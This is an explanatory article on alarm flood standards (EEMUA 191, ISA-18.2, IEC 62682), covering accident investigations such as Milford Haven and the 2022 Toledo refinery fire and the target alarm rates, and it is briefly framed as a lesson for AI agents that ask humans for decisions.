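# Alarm flood standards in the process industries and what they suggest for AI agents that escalate to humans

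## What process alarms are and what the standards cover

Alarm management is the engineering practice of deciding which conditions in an industrial plant should interrupt the operator, and limiting those interruptions to what one person can handle. It developed in refineries, chemical plants and power stations, where investigators of major accidents have often named poor alarm systems as a contributing factor. Three documents shape the practice: the British guide EEMUA 191, the American standard ISA-18.2 and the international standard IEC 62682. Designers of AI agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own and stop to ask a human for a decision) now face a similar problem, because the person answering the agents' requests can handle only a limited number.

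### In the control room

In the process industries, an operator is a person who watches and adjusts a section of plant through screens. A computer system called the control system does most of the minute-to-minute work. It reads sensors for temperature, pressure, level and flow, and adjusts valves and pumps to keep those readings at their targets. The operator changes the targets, starts and stops equipment, and deals with whatever the control system cannot. A large site has several operator positions, each with its own console and section of plant, so engineers count alarms per position rather than per site. A separate protective system can shut equipment down without waiting for anyone, which is called an automatic trip.

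An alarm setpoint is the value at which the control system raises an alarm. In an invented example, a tank's level normally sits near 60%, an automatic trip closes the inlet at 95%, and an engineer sets the high-level alarm at 85%. If the level climbs one percentage point a minute, ten minutes pass between the alarm and the trip. The operator has less time than that to respond because the process itself takes time to react, as a diagram in ABB's *Alarm Management* (2021), a set of training slides from the automation supplier, shows. If the level needs two minutes to turn around after someone throttles the inlet, the operator has eight minutes to notice the alarm, work out the cause and act. A higher setpoint would shorten that time, while a lower one would produce alarms during normal operation.

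When the level crosses 85%, a buzzer sounds and an indicator blinks. The operator acknowledges the alarm by pressing a button or touching the screen, which silences the buzzer and turns the blinking light steady. The light goes out only when the level returns to normal, according to the IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021), guidance from a group within Britain's Institution of Chemical Engineers. Acknowledging an alarm shows that someone pressed the button, but it doesn't fix the problem, and a busy operator can do it without understanding the message.

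Engineers have names for the common ways in which this sequence goes wrong:

- A chattering alarm switches on and off repeatedly within a short time, for instance because a noisy measurement hovers around the setpoint.
- A standing alarm, or stale alarm, stays active for a long time. The IChemE Safety Centre gives 24 hours as an example.
- An alarm flood is a period in which alarms arrive faster than the operator can handle them. The usual count starts at more than ten alarms in ten minutes, and the same guidance treats the flood as over once the rate drops below five in ten minutes.
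- Suppression means preventing an alarm from reaching the operator. Designers can build it into the control logic, and maintenance staff can take an alarm out of service. Operators can also hide a nuisance alarm for a while, which the trade calls shelving.

### How alarms became cheap

Until the 1970s, operators worked in front of wired panels. Each alarm had its own lamp, which used panel space and took engineering time to specify and install, so someone had to justify adding it. As a result, panels had fewer alarms. They also showed everything at once, and an operator could recognise a familiar fault from the pattern of lit lamps. On a modern system, according to ABB, an engineer configures an alarm with a mouse click at almost no extra cost. Plants began to use alarms for status indications and general notices as well as for trouble, while operators could now see only the part of the process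 shown on the screen.

Other practices also add alarms. Equipment often arrives with its supplier's alarms already switched on, and formal hazard reviews can add large numbers at once. ABB, which sells alarm-improvement work, explains the growth in its slides but does not measure it, since it does not compare the number of alarms on wired panels with the number on modern systems. It is still plausible that the price of hardware once limited the number of alarms, though nobody planned it, and that rules became necessary when that price fell to nearly nothing.

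### What counts as an alarm

IEC 62682 defines an alarm as an "audible and/or visible means of indicating to the ..." an equipment malfunction, a process deviation, or an abnormal condition "requiring a timely response". The definition in the third edition of EEMUA 191, from 2013, begins the same way but ends at "an equipment or process malfunction or abnormal condition" and doesn't mention a response.

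*Alarm Management*, a page by the safety consultancy exida, goes through the longer definition phrase by phrase and shows what each part excludes. A limit that only logs data or triggers an automatic action is not an alarm, because it indicates nothing to anyone. A message meant for a maintenance technician or a manager is not an alarm either, because it is not for the operator. "Pump stopped" and "valve closed" don't qualify when they report normal events, though a pump that stops when it should be running has malfunctioned and may well qualify. The closing words limit alarms to conditions that require the operator to take a defined action promptly.

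The high level in the filling tank qualifies as an alarm because the level is abnormal, the operator can throttle the inlet, and delay would end in a trip. Suppose instead that a sensor detects early wear in a pump bearing, and the right response is to replace the bearing at next month's maintenance stop. Under the wording of EEMUA's third edition, this could count as an alarm because it tells the operator about an equipment malfunction. Under IEC 62682 it is not an alarm, because the operator has no action to take on this shift. The maintenance team still needs the information, but should get it by another route. ISA's *Guidelines for Non-alarm Notifications* (2023) sorts such messages into alerts, prompts and notices, and covers how to send them to people other than the operator.

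The two definitions differ less in practice than in wording. One of EEMUA's objectives for reviewing alarms, which ABB reproduces, is that all alarms have defined responses, so a plant that followed the whole guide would also remove the bearing message, but at a later step. ISA added the word "timely" to the American standard in 2016 to match the international text, according to exida's *New version of ISA 18.2 alarm management standard is released* (2016). Neither text specifies how many minutes count as timely.

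### The guide and the two standards

| Document | Kind | Editions |
|---|---|---|
| EEMUA 191 | Guide from an association of industrial plant users | 1999, 2007, 2013, 2024 |
| ISA-18.2 | American national standard | 2009, 2016 |
| IEC 62682 | International standard | 2014, 2022 |

The guide came first, in 1999. The Engineering Equipment and Materials Users' Association (EEMUA) published it with input from the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator. HSE still uses the 1994 explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, to explain why alarm design matters.

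Ten years later the International Society of Automation (ISA), a professional body based in the United States, issued ISA-18.2. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) adapted that text into IEC 62682, in work led by the two chairs of ISA's committee. According to Bassett's *ISA18 Update* (2021), the IEC version dropped criteria specific to one country, and ISA then used it as the starting point for its 2016 edition. The current international text, IEC's *Management of alarm systems for the process industries* (2022), draws on ISA's 2016 edition and describes its own changes as minor. The main change adds packaged systems, which are self-contained units such as refrigeration machines.

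With this much borrowing, agreement between the two standards is weak evidence that either is right. The EEMUA 191 guide isn't independent evidence either, because IEC's drafters tried to keep their terms consistent with it, and EEMUA has since moved its terms towards IEC's.

That last step came with the fourth edition of the guide, in December 2024. Operations Engineer's *EEMUA releases guidance on industrial alarm systems* (2024) lists three changes: a new structure meant to make the guide easier to use, terminology that matches the latest standards, and new material on remote sites. The table of contents of EEMUA's *Alarm Systems* (2024) places the remote material in a section on control rooms that are unoccupied or far from the plant, including the telemetry that links them and the role of field staff in handling alarms. It also lists alerts, events and prompts as functions similar to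 alarms but distinct from them.

ISA has not yet published a third edition of ISA-18.2, as far as its public listings show. In December 2022, ISA said work on the next version would begin in 2023, a year later than previously planned. ISA's catalogue still offered the 2016 edition in April 2026, and ISA announced no successor in its June 2026 publication news. The American National Standards Institute's web shop labels the 2016 edition, ISA's *Management of Alarm Systems for the Process Industries* (2016), "Historical" but lists no replacement.

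The US Chemical Safety Board (CSB), a federal agency that investigates chemical accidents, has also pressed for a revision. In June 2024, after investigating a 2022 fire that killed two workers at the BP-Husky refinery in Ohio, it asked ISA to add performance targets for single alarm floods. CSB's *Recommendation Status Change Summary* (2025) reports that ISA answered with a plan and a timetable, and that the board judged the response acceptable but left the request open.

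### The lifecycle in outline

ISA's 2009 edition organized alarm management as a lifecycle, and the later documents kept that structure. A new plant starts by writing an alarm philosophy, which defines what counts as an alarm, how to set priorities and who is responsible. Engineers then identify possible alarms and put each one through rationalization, a review in which they check it against the philosophy and record why they keep, change or remove it. In the same review, they give each alarm a priority based on how bad the consequence would be and how much time the operator has. Detailed design, implementation, operation and maintenance follow. Monitoring shows whether the system performs as intended, management of change controls later alterations, and periodic audits check the whole process. An existing plant can instead start by measuring its current alarms or with an audit.

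### What force the documents have

EEMUA 191 is an advisory guide with no mandatory requirements, so, as ABB points out, a company cannot claim to comply with it. IEC 62682 is a standard that uses "shall" for requirements, "should" for recommendations and "may" for what is permitted. An auditor can check a plant against each "shall". The target alarm rates, probably the best-known part of these documents, appear in the standard's summary of recommended metrics.

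IEC describes its publications as recommendations for international use, so even requirements worded with "shall" are not law. They bind a company that claims to conform, or one whose regulator or customer insists on conformity. Regulators vary widely in how strongly they insist on it.

In *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) instructs inspectors of hazardous sites to verify that companies have applied "relevant good practice" to alarms they rely on to reduce the risk of a major accident. For alarm systems, that means BS EN 62682, the British adoption of the international standard. HSE expects more documentation, training and testing for these safety alarms than for ordinary ones. The guidance lists EEMUA 191 only as a related document, which understates its influence. A former HSE inspector, writing in *Alarm management* on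 the site Human Factors 101, calls EEMUA 191 "my key reference" for assessing oil, gas and chemical plants.

The European Union's binding *Directive 2012/18/EU* (2012), known as Seveso III, covers sites that hold large quantities of dangerous substances. Their safety management systems must include procedures for alarm management and take account of available information on best practice in monitoring and control. The relevant annex names no alarm standard and sets no alarm rate, so companies and national inspectors have to decide what best practice means.

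In the United States, the most explicit rule applies to pipelines that carry hazardous liquids. Unlike the alarm standards, it uses "operator" to mean the pipeline company and "controller" to mean the person at the screens. Under the federal regulation, eCFR's *Control room management*, each company that runs its pipeline through a remote control system must have a written alarm management plan. Every month, it must identify safety-related points that have produced false alarms or had their alarms inhibited for longer than the associated work required. At least once a year, it must examine how much activity it directs at each controller, to make sure they have time to analyse and react to incoming alarms. The rule gives no figure for how many alarms are too many. Slides from the state pipeline regulator, the Railroad Commission of Texas' *Control Room Management* (2016), refer companies to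 ISA-18.2 and to API 1167, a pipeline alarm practice from the American Petroleum Institute, for measuring controller workload.

The standards apply less directly to American refineries and chemical plants. Federal workplace safety rules require "recognised and generally accepted good engineering practices", and ABB presents conformity with IEC 62682 as a way to show that a plant follows them. Accident investigations have also led American plants to use the British guide, EEMUA 191. After the BP-Husky fire, the CSB also made recommendations to the Ohio Refining Company, which rewrote the refinery's alarm philosophy to include guidance from EEMUA 191. According to the CSB's *Status Change Summary*, the company now reviews its alarm floods daily and monthly, and tracks every console that exceeds a set number of alarms in ten minutes.

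## Accidents in which alarms overwhelmed or failed operators

Alarms have contributed to major accidents in two ways. In some accidents, so many alarms went off at once that operators missed the one that mattered. In others, an instrument stuck or an alarm failed, and the operators had no warning. Investigators also found causes that had little to do with alarms, including unchecked changes to the plant, poor screens, neglected maintenance and decisions to keep the plant running when it should have stopped.

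### Milford Haven, 1994

On the morning of 24 July 1994, an electrical storm disturbed several units at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, including the catalytic cracking unit, which breaks heavy oil into lighter products such as petrol. The operators spent about five hours trying to steady the cracking unit. At 13:23 a cloud of escaped hydrocarbons exploded, injuring 26 people, none of them seriously, and badly damaging the refinery.

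In its investigation report, HSE traced the release to a valve. Liquid in this part of the unit flows through a chain of vessels, each emptying into the next through a control valve. During the upset, the outlet valve of one vessel, the debutaniser, stayed shut while the control system showed it as open. Liquid kept flowing in until the vessel was full, and could then leave only through the pressure relief valves. These discharge into the pipes leading to the flare, the tall stack where a refinery burns off unwanted gas.

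A drum ahead of the flare catches any liquid so that only gas reaches the stack. It also filled, and an earlier modification had reduced how fast its pumps could empty it. The drum's high-level alarm went off at 12:56, and nobody is known to have seen it. Liquid then entered the drum's outlet pipe and broke it, and about 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons escaped. The explosion came 27 minutes after the alarm.

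The control system had about 2,040 configured alarms, and 87% of them were high priority. In the last 10.7 minutes before the explosion, the two operators received 275 alarms, or about one every 2.3 seconds. If they had split the work evenly, each would have had less than five seconds to read an alarm, understand it and decide what to do. HSE took the count from the only surviving alarm journal (the control system's own log), so the true number could be higher.

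Those 10.7 minutes began at about 13:12, a quarter of an hour after the flare drum's alarm had sounded, so the count doesn't fully explain why the alarm was missed. Neither operator was likely to find it later, because by then the list was growing by about 26 entries a minute. Its priority would not have made it stand out either, since nearly nine in ten configured alarms were ranked high.

The Health and Safety Executive's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, a summary of the case, lists the excessive alarms as one failing among several. It puts their effect modestly: they made the operators' response less effective. The other failings were:

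- The control system showed a shut valve as open.
- Maintenance of the plant and its instruments was inadequate.
- The company had modified the plant without assessing what might follow.
- The control room graphics gave no overview of the process.
- Staff tried to keep the unit running when they should have shut it down.

Fewer alarms would not have corrected the valve's false indication. To detect that error, the operators needed to compare the flow into the vessel with the flow out of it, and the graphics did not help them do that. But the flare drum alarm was correct and came nearly half an hour before the explosion, which gave them a second chance to act. An operator who noticed it would have known that liquid was collecting where it should not be, even without knowing why, and that might have been reason enough to shut the unit down.

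In Recommendation 6 of its investigation report, HSE asks companies to make safety-critical alarms, including those on flare systems, distinguishable from other alarms, and to limit alarms to the number an operator can effectively monitor. HSE adds that the ultimate safety of a plant should not rely on an operator's response to a control system alarm. The recommendation gives no figure for how many alarms an operator can monitor, but EEMUA's guide, published two years after the report, does.

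### Toledo, 2022

The fire at the BP-Husky refinery near Toledo, Ohio, on 20 September 2022 is much more fully documented. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Fatal Naphtha Release and Fire at BP-Husky Toledo Refinery* (2024) matches the alarm log against radio recordings, instrument readings and interviews.

The trouble started the night before, on 19 September, a fairly quiet day when the console averaged about nine alarms an hour. At 22:40 an alarm sounded for a high water level in a drum that separates water from naphtha, a light liquid similar to petrol, and the operator acknowledged it. The water kept rising, and about an hour later it began to spill into the naphtha. Operators expected this to happen only when the display read 100%, but it happened at 69% because a change to the level instrument earlier that year had shifted the reading without anyone realising. An alarm set at 60% therefore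 gave them much less time than they had reason to expect.

The water disturbed equipment downstream. Soon after 07:00 relief valves opened and shook the pipework, and at 08:12 a small drain line broke off and released naphtha, which did not ignite. Staff shut down the naphtha hydrotreater, which removes sulphur. They also bypassed the neighbouring gas plant, but this left an open path from one of its towers to the refinery's fuel gas system. The crude oil distillation unit kept running, with only one place left to send its naphtha. Pressure at the top of its main tower exceeded the relief valves' setting 11 times during the day shift.

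From 06:50 to 18:49 the console recorded 3,712 alarms, an average of one every 12 seconds. Only two of the ten-minute periods had fewer than ten alarms. One operator normally ran this console, but the night shift had two. The regular operator had recently qualified and had worked alone in the control room for less than a month, so an operator with six years' experience had come in to help.

| Time | Event |
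|---|---|
| 16:56 | The night shift starts to cut the light crude oil feeding the main tower. The feed reaches zero by 17:11, which upsets the tower again. |
| 17:39 | High-level alarms sound on the drum that collects naphtha from the top of the tower. |
| 17:41 | An operator opens a valve to send the excess naphtha to the bypassed gas plant. The day shift had closed the bottom outlet of the tower that receives it. |
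| 17:53 | High-level alarms sound on the gas plant tower. |
| 18:06 | An operator shelves both of those alarms. |
| 18:09 | Naphtha overflows into the fuel gas drum, which normally holds only gas for the furnaces and boilers. |
| 18:10 | The fuel gas drum's high-level alarms sound. |
| 18:16 | An operator radios workers in the plant to check the drum, and they begin draining it. |
| 18:30 | A gas detector near the drum sounds its local horn. The matching alarm in the control room is disabled. |
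| 18:38 | Two workers open a maintenance valve on the drum, releasing naphtha onto the ground. |
| 18:46 | The vapour ignites, probably at a nearby furnace. |
| 19:04 | An operator works out where the naphtha is coming from and closes the valve opened at 17:41. |

The two workers at the drum, who were brothers, died of their injuries. The fire and the day's earlier events caused about $597 million in damage and lost use of the plant.

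Between the start of the night shift and the fire, the console received at least 24 alarms in every ten-minute period, with a peak of 281. That peak is close to the rate at Milford Haven, where 275 alarms arrived in 10.7 minutes, or about 257 in ten. From 18:10 through 18:17, while the fuel gas drum was filling, 55 alarms arrived. The drum's alarm was high priority and colour-coded, but about six minutes passed before an operator called anyone. The CSB concluded that the alarm flood probably caused the delay. One operator remembered feeling very overwhelmed at that point: "almost everything's in manual and alarms are still just pouring in."

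A faster call would probably not have been enough, because naphtha could enter the drum faster than workers could drain it through closed pipework. The refinery had no written procedure for a high level in the drum, so the operators asked someone outside to drain it, as they usually did for high levels. The remedy was to close the valve opened at 17:41, but the operators had to work out where the liquid was coming from to know that. The alarm flood probably did most of its harm by taking up the time and attention they needed to work this out.

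Between 17:30 and 18:45 the operators' console received 765 alarms from 203 sources, and six of those sources produced nearly half of the alarms. The most frequent alarm was for high flow from the gas plant to the fuel gas drum, which was the path the naphtha was taking. At 18:30 it went off 22 times in one minute, so it had become a chattering alarm in the middle of an alarm flood. The CSB found no evidence that anyone in the control room acted on it.

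An operator also shelved the high-level alarms on the gas plant tower, which removed another clue. The operators had sent naphtha to the tower on purpose, hoping to store it in a vessel further along, so the alarms may have seemed redundant. But the tower's bottom outlet was closed, so the naphtha could not reach that vessel. The tower overflowed three minutes after the operator shelved the alarms.

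Some instruments also gave wrong readings or failed to sound alarms. A configuration error had disabled the control room's alarm for the gas detector, although the reading was still available on the screen. Engineers had calibrated one of the drum's two level instruments for a liquid about as dense as water. With lighter naphtha in the drum, its reading stuck at about 67%, so its upper alarm never sounded. When the workers opened a small valve beside that instrument, the reading dropped to zero even though the drum was still full, and an operator said over the radio that the level might have broken.

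The investigators concluded cautiously that operators less overloaded by alarms "might have identified" the overflow and stopped it. A similar event at the same refinery gives this some support. In November 2019, naphtha reached the fuel gas drum through the same bypass, and operators troubleshooting the problem closed the same valve before any liquid reached the furnaces. So the refinery's operators could diagnose the fault. But the 2019 upset began with a loss of steam and developed differently, so it is weak evidence of what fewer alarms would have changed.

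The CSB named the release of naphtha to the ground as the cause of the accident and listed the alarm system as one of five contributing factors. The other four were:

- The refinery lacked effective protection against overflowing vessels and relied too much on people to step in.
- Nobody shut the unit down or put it into hot circulation, a holding mode in which oil circulates without normal production.
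- The refinery's policies for abnormal situations were ineffective.
- The company had failed to learn from earlier incidents, including the one in 2019.

Steve Owens, the chair of the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, said that "nearly everything that could go wrong did go wrong during this incident" (U.S. Chemical Safety Board, 2024). The investigators concluded that a shutdown during the day would probably have let the operators cope with the alarms. But the alarms made it harder to see that the plant needed to shut down. The board therefore asked the refinery's new owner, the Ohio Refining Company, to give employees clear authority to stop unsafe work and to emphasize using it during alarm floods.

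### Why Toledo's monthly averages looked good

For much of 2022, the same console had performed well by the refinery's usual measures. BP rated each console at one of three levels: "target", "improving" or "challenging", with "challenging" the worst. The CSB compiled the figures:

| Period in 2022 | Average alarms per hour | Ten-minute periods with more than ten alarms | BP rating |
|---|---|---|---|
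| January | 4.85 | 0.18% | Target |
| February | 5.65 | 0.30% | Target |
| March | 8.13 | 1.32% | Improving |
| July (restart after maintenance) | 31.17 | 13.13% | Challenging |
| August (restart after a partial shutdown) | 15.39 | 3.94% | Improving |
| 19 September | 9.46 | 0.69% | Improving / Target |
| 20 September | 254.50 | 68.75% | Challenging |

On 20 September, 99 of the 144 ten-minute periods counted as floods, compared with about eight of 4,464 in all of January. The 20 September figure includes alarms set off by the fire, but there had already been nearly twelve hours of flood before the fire began.

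January's figure was accurate, but it mainly reflected steady running, when few alarms occur and operators need them least. Those quiet hours far outnumber the upsets in a monthly average. The CSB uses the ISA-18.2 target, that a system should be in flood less than about 1% of the time, to illustrate this problem. One percent of a 30-day month is 7.2 hours, so a plant could meet the target even if one operator faced seven hours of continuous flood in a single shift.

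If the other 29 days of September at Toledo had matched January, the whole month, including 20 September, would have averaged about 13 alarms an hour, and about 2.5% of its ten-minute periods would have been floods. That share of floods would have missed the 1% target. But August was worse on both measures and was still rated "improving", the middle rating in BP's scheme. September could therefore have received the same rating despite a fatal fire and twelve hours of flood.

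The records did contain a warning from July, when the restart pushed the console to 31 alarms an hour and into the worst rating. This suggested that the console performed badly whenever the plant was not running steadily. BP's guidance already noted that the largest alarm loads usually follow a major upset, and that improving performance at those times was particularly important. Its secondary measure was the number of alarms in any ten-minute period, and more than 50 counted as "challenging". The console exceeded that level for about four hours on 20 September before the fire.

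After the accident, the Ohio Refining Company issued a new alarm philosophy in June 2023, but it still measured floods as a percentage of each month. In June 2024, the CSB recommended that the company stop relying solely on a monthly average, analyse individual floods, use EEMUA's figures for alarm rates after an upset, and reduce the duration and peak alarm rates of floods. The CSB closed the recommendation as satisfied on 19 December 2024, after the company had revised the philosophy again and begun reviewing floods daily. The CSB also said that a separate rationalization effort had "significantly improved" the crude unit's console, but its summary gives no alarm rates to show by how much.

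ISA-18.2, the standard that Toledo's measures resembled, has the same gap. It advises plants to record the number of floods, the length of each one, the alarms in it and its peak rate, but sets no targets for any of these. The CSB has asked ISA to add targets for all four, or at least for the peak rate.

The CSB's argument for short-term targets is convincing on measurement, because monthly figures can hide the hours that matter most. It is less certain that a target for peak alarm rates would have prevented the fire. BP already had a measure of alarms per ten minutes and a poor result from July, so the refinery also needed someone to act on the numbers it had.

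### Three Mile Island and Longford

Alarm floods were a known problem long before Milford Haven. On 28 March 1979, at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, a relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape from the reactor. The operators believed it had closed, because the light on their panel showed only whether the control system had signalled it to close. More than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes, according to the Kemeny Commission, the presidential commission that investigated the accident. The plant had no way to suppress the unimportant ones. The printer that logged the alarms fell more than two hours behind.

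The operators misjudged how much water the reactor held and cut back the emergency supply. About half of the core melted, although little radiation escaped and nobody died. As at Milford Haven, a display had misled the operators about the position of one valve while they were also dealing with many alarms. The false indication probably mattered more than the alarms, since it supported a mistaken picture of the plant that clearer alarms might not have corrected.

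*Lessons from Longford* (2000), by the sociologist Andrew Hopkins, describes how operators at Esso's gas plant in Longford, Australia, had grown used to running the plant with alarms active over a long period. They received hundreds of alarms a day, far fewer than the roughly 6,100 that Toledo's console received on 20 September 2022. But if most alarms need no response, operators learn to carry on working through all of them, including real warnings.

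On the night of 24 September 1998, liquid rose too high in one of Longford's vessels despite a high-level alarm. The upset that followed stopped the flow of warm oil to a heat exchanger, which became far colder than its steel could safely withstand. When staff restarted the flow the next day, the metal cracked. The escaping gas caught fire, killing two workers and injuring eight, and much of the state of Victoria lost its gas supply for about two weeks. The operators did not know that restarting warm oil in a very cold exchanger could break it, and they could not have learned this from an alarm. The ignored alarm therefore helps explain how the upset began more than why staff restarted the flow.

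### Texas City and Buncefield

In two accidents in 2005, operators had too few working alarms. On 23 March, staff at BP's Texas City refinery were restarting a unit after maintenance. They filled a distillation tower with flammable liquid while the valve that should have drained its base was closed. The tower overflowed into a blowdown drum, a vessel that collects discharges from relief valves, and liquid and vapour escaped from the drum into the open air. The vapour cloud ignited, killing 15 workers and injuring 180.

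The CSB returned to the Texas City accident in its Toledo investigation because BP had again overfilled a tower. The high-level alarm on the Texas City tower sounded and stayed active throughout the startup, but it did not lead to an appropriate response. Operators often filled the tower above the range of its level instrument during startups, so they expected the condition that triggered the alarm. The alarm on the blowdown drum never activated.

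The CSB's original investigation, published in 2007, found that a second high-level alarm on the tower had also failed. The level instrument, which covered only the bottom few metres of the tower and was calibrated for a different liquid, gave a believable but wrong reading. Shortly before the release, it showed about 2.4 metres and falling, when the real level was probably about 48 metres. The operators were used to ignoring one alarm, two others did not work, and the instrument reading suggested that the level was under control.

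On 11 December a petrol tank overflowed at the Buncefield oil depot, north of London. According to the British authorities that investigated, the tank's gauge stuck at about 03:00, so the screen showed a constant level while a pipeline kept filling the tank. The tank had alarms at several levels, but they all depended on that gauge, so none sounded. A separate switch should have raised an alarm and closed the inlet when the petrol got too high, but it did neither because nobody had fitted the padlock needed to hold its test lever in the working position. Petrol began to spill at about 05:37, and the vapour exploded at 06:01, injuring 43 people.

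A lower alarm rate would not have helped at Buncefield, because an operator who sees no alarms cannot tell a stable tank from a failed gauge. Measures against alarm floods can create the same weakness. Toledo's operators lost track of the filling tower after one of them shelved its alarms, and a configuration error left the control room without its gas alarm. Both changes would have counted as improvements if measured by alarms per hour.

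### How much the alarms contributed

The investigators of these four accidents described the part played by alarms and named other causes:

| Accident | Part played by alarms | Other causes |
|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | More than 100 within minutes, with no way to set the minor ones aside | Inadequate training, confusing procedures, poor control room design, and failure to pass on lessons from a similar incident at another plant |
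| Longford, 1998 | Operators used to working with active alarms | Inadequate training about cold metal, no systematic hazard study of the plant, and engineers moved away from the site |
| Texas City, 2005 | One alarm without an effective response, and two that failed | A wrong level reading, tired and understaffed operators, cost cutting, an outdated discharge system, and occupied trailers close to the unit |
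| Buncefield, 2005 | None sounded | A gauge that had stuck repeatedly, a switch that staff did not understand, and pressure to handle more fuel |

These accidents cannot show how often a flood leads to disaster, because investigators study plants after accidents and rarely examine floods that end without harm. Toledo's figures suggest that such floods may be common. In July 2022, the console was in flood for 13% of the month, or about 98 hours, without a comparable accident, so a flood alone was clearly not enough to cause one. In September, the flood coincided with an open path into the fuel gas system, a new operator, a closed outlet and no written procedure.

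Overfilling was a larger common factor than the number of alarms. At Milford Haven, Texas City and Toledo, liquid flowed into a vessel whose outlet was shut, and at Buncefield it flowed into a tank that was already full. A device that closes the inlet when the level gets too high works without anyone reading an alarm. Toledo's designers had considered one for the gas plant tower, but the team reviewing the design in 2016 deleted it. The project's documents include a comment that automatic closure was "good design" but that a relief valve was enough. The relief valve could protect the tower from excess pressure but not stop naphtha from overflowing through the bypass.

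The CSB's first recommendation to the refinery's new owner was to install engineered controls against overfilling that "do not rely solely on human intervention". HSE had similarly written after Milford Haven that a plant's ultimate safety should not depend on an operator's response to an alarm. Such controls also need care, as the one at Buncefield failed because it lacked a padlock.

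## Target alarm rates and how to measure a plant against them

The first widely circulated targets for alarm rates came from EEMUA's 1999 guide, and ISA and the IEC built on them. VanCamp (2016) noted in *Alarm Management By the Numbers* that the measures had changed little in the fifteen years after the guide.

The best-known target is an average of about one alarm every ten minutes, or 144 a day, for each operator position while the plant runs normally. The documents treat twice that rate as the most that is manageable over a long period.

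### The figures

| Measure, per operator position | ISA-18.2 (2016) and IEC 62682 (2014) | EEMUA 191 (third edition, 2013) |
|---|---|---|
| Average in normal running | About 1 per ten minutes | Fewer than 1 per ten minutes |
| Highest manageable average | About 2 per ten minutes | 2 per ten minutes |
| Peak | No more than 10 in any ten minutes | Fewer than 10 in the first ten minutes after a major upset |
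| Time in flood | Under 1% | No separate figure |
| Hours with more than 30 alarms | Under 1% | No figure |
| Time above the target for normal running | No figure | Under 10% |
| Standing alarms | Fewer than 5 on any day | Fewer than 10 |
| Shelved alarms | No figure | Fewer than 30 |
| Chattering and fleeting alarms | None | No figure |
| Ten most frequent alarms, as a share of the total | Under 1%, or 5% at most | Discussed, but no target |
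| Unauthorised suppressions | None | No figure |

The figures for each document come from the IChemE Safety Centre, ABB and *De-mystifying Alarm Management Standards*, a white paper from Honeywell, another automation supplier. The numbers now in use are probably much the same, because IEC made only minor changes in its 2022 edition and EEMUA's 2024 guide still has tables for the long-term average, alarms after a major upset and standing alarms.

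The summaries disagree about how the standards measure the peak alarm rate. ABB lists the first ten minutes after an upset for both IEC and EEMUA. Honeywell says that ISA has no such measure, and the IChemE Safety Centre gives the ISA and IEC figure as a maximum for any ten minutes. Software can find the worst ten minutes in a log, but to apply EEMUA's measure someone has to decide when the upset began, which Honeywell says usually means analysing the log by hand.

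A fleeting alarm switches on and off quickly, for example within ten seconds, but doesn't necessarily repeat. The most common test for a chattering alarm is three or more activations within a minute. EEMUA's limits on standing and shelved alarms apply to control systems with more than 1,000 configured alarms, and the limit on shelved alarms excludes those shelved for maintenance. According to Siemens' *Setting a new standard in alarm management* (2010), more than half of the standing alarms in many control rooms come from pumps, fans and other motors that aren't running.

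The target for the ten most frequent alarms only works on a long record. If a position receives 144 alarms in a day, each from a different source, any ten of them make up 7% of the total, so the plant misses the 5% limit even though no alarm went off twice. The top ten sources can't account for as little as 5% of alarms until the log holds 200, or 1% until it holds 1,000. At the target rate, that takes about a day and a half for the 5% limit and a week for 1%. According to *Best practice management of industrial process control alarm floods* (Guy, 2016), an engineering dissertation that reviews both documents, ISA suggests comparing 30 days of data with the targets, which is long enough to avoid the problem. Few plants are close to this limit. VanCamp describes a common pattern in which ten sources out of many thousands produce about 80% of the alarms.

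### Why one in ten minutes

The IChemE Safety Centre explains the average by saying it expects an operator to need about ten minutes to assess an alarm, act on it and see the process start to recover before being ready for the next one.

EEMUA calculates workload by multiplying the average alarm rate by the average time taken to respond, a formula Guy reproduces. If each alarm takes ten minutes, one alarm per ten minutes keeps the operator busy all the time, and two, the "manageable" rate, would take twice the time available. That rate therefore makes sense only if most alarms take five minutes or less, or if the operator can deal with a second alarm while waiting for the process to respond to the first. Both conditions seem plausible on a quiet day but unlikely during an upset, when the alarms are harder to diagnose and the response to one may depend on another.

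VanCamp, who markets alarm software for Emerson and votes on ISA's alarm committee, says the targets are based largely on the practical experience of the companies that helped write the documents, and that validating them will take more research on operators' performance. The targets are therefore informed rules of thumb, and there is no reason to think a plant with 1.1 alarms per ten minutes is much worse off than one with 0.9.

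### What a plant must do and what it should do

IEC 62682 requires companies that claim conformance to measure their alarm systems' performance, but the target figures are only recommendations.

Each site sets its own alarm targets. Siemens advises companies to write the acceptable alarm load into the alarm philosophy, and the IChemE Safety Centre warns that the published targets suit large plants with centralised control rooms, so smaller plants and other industries may need to adjust them. Many sites also set an action limit, a looser figure at which someone has to investigate. In VanCamp's example of a typical report, the target for time in flood is 1% and the action limit is 5%, or 36 hours in a 30-day month. The action limit for the average alarm rate is 18 an hour, 1.5 times the highest manageable rate.

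The recommendations still have some force because American regulators and accident investigators evaluate systems against ISA-18.2, according to ISA's *From managing to optimizing alarms*.

ISA's *Alarm Monitoring, Assessment, and Audit* (2022), a technical report that accompanies the standard, distinguishes the three activities in its title. Monitoring means measuring and reporting the numbers. Assessment compares them, along with evidence that is harder to quantify, against the site's goals. An audit also examines working practices, such as how the site controls changes to its alarms. ISA recommends continuing all three after a project ends because a well-designed system can perform badly after startup, and a good one can deteriorate as sensors age and the process changes.

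An analyst uses the control system's log to count the new alarms that reached one operator position in each ten-minute slot (144 slots a day). The count excludes acknowledgements and any alarms that filters kept off the screen. Almost every rate in the table comes from these counts.

### When a flood starts and ends

Under EEMUA's rule, a ten-minute slot with more than ten new alarms starts a flood, and a slot with fewer than five ends it. Here is an invented log for one operator position:

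| Slot | New alarms | In flood? |
|---|---|---|
| 09:00–09:10 | 2 | No |
| 09:10–09:20 | 9 | No |
| 09:20–09:30 | 14 | Yes, the flood starts |
| 09:30–09:40 | 31 | Yes |
| 09:40–09:50 | 8 | Yes |
| 09:50–10:00 | 12 | Yes |
| 10:00–10:10 | 5 | Yes |
| 10:10–10:20 | 3 | No, the flood is over |
| 10:20–10:30 | 1 | No |

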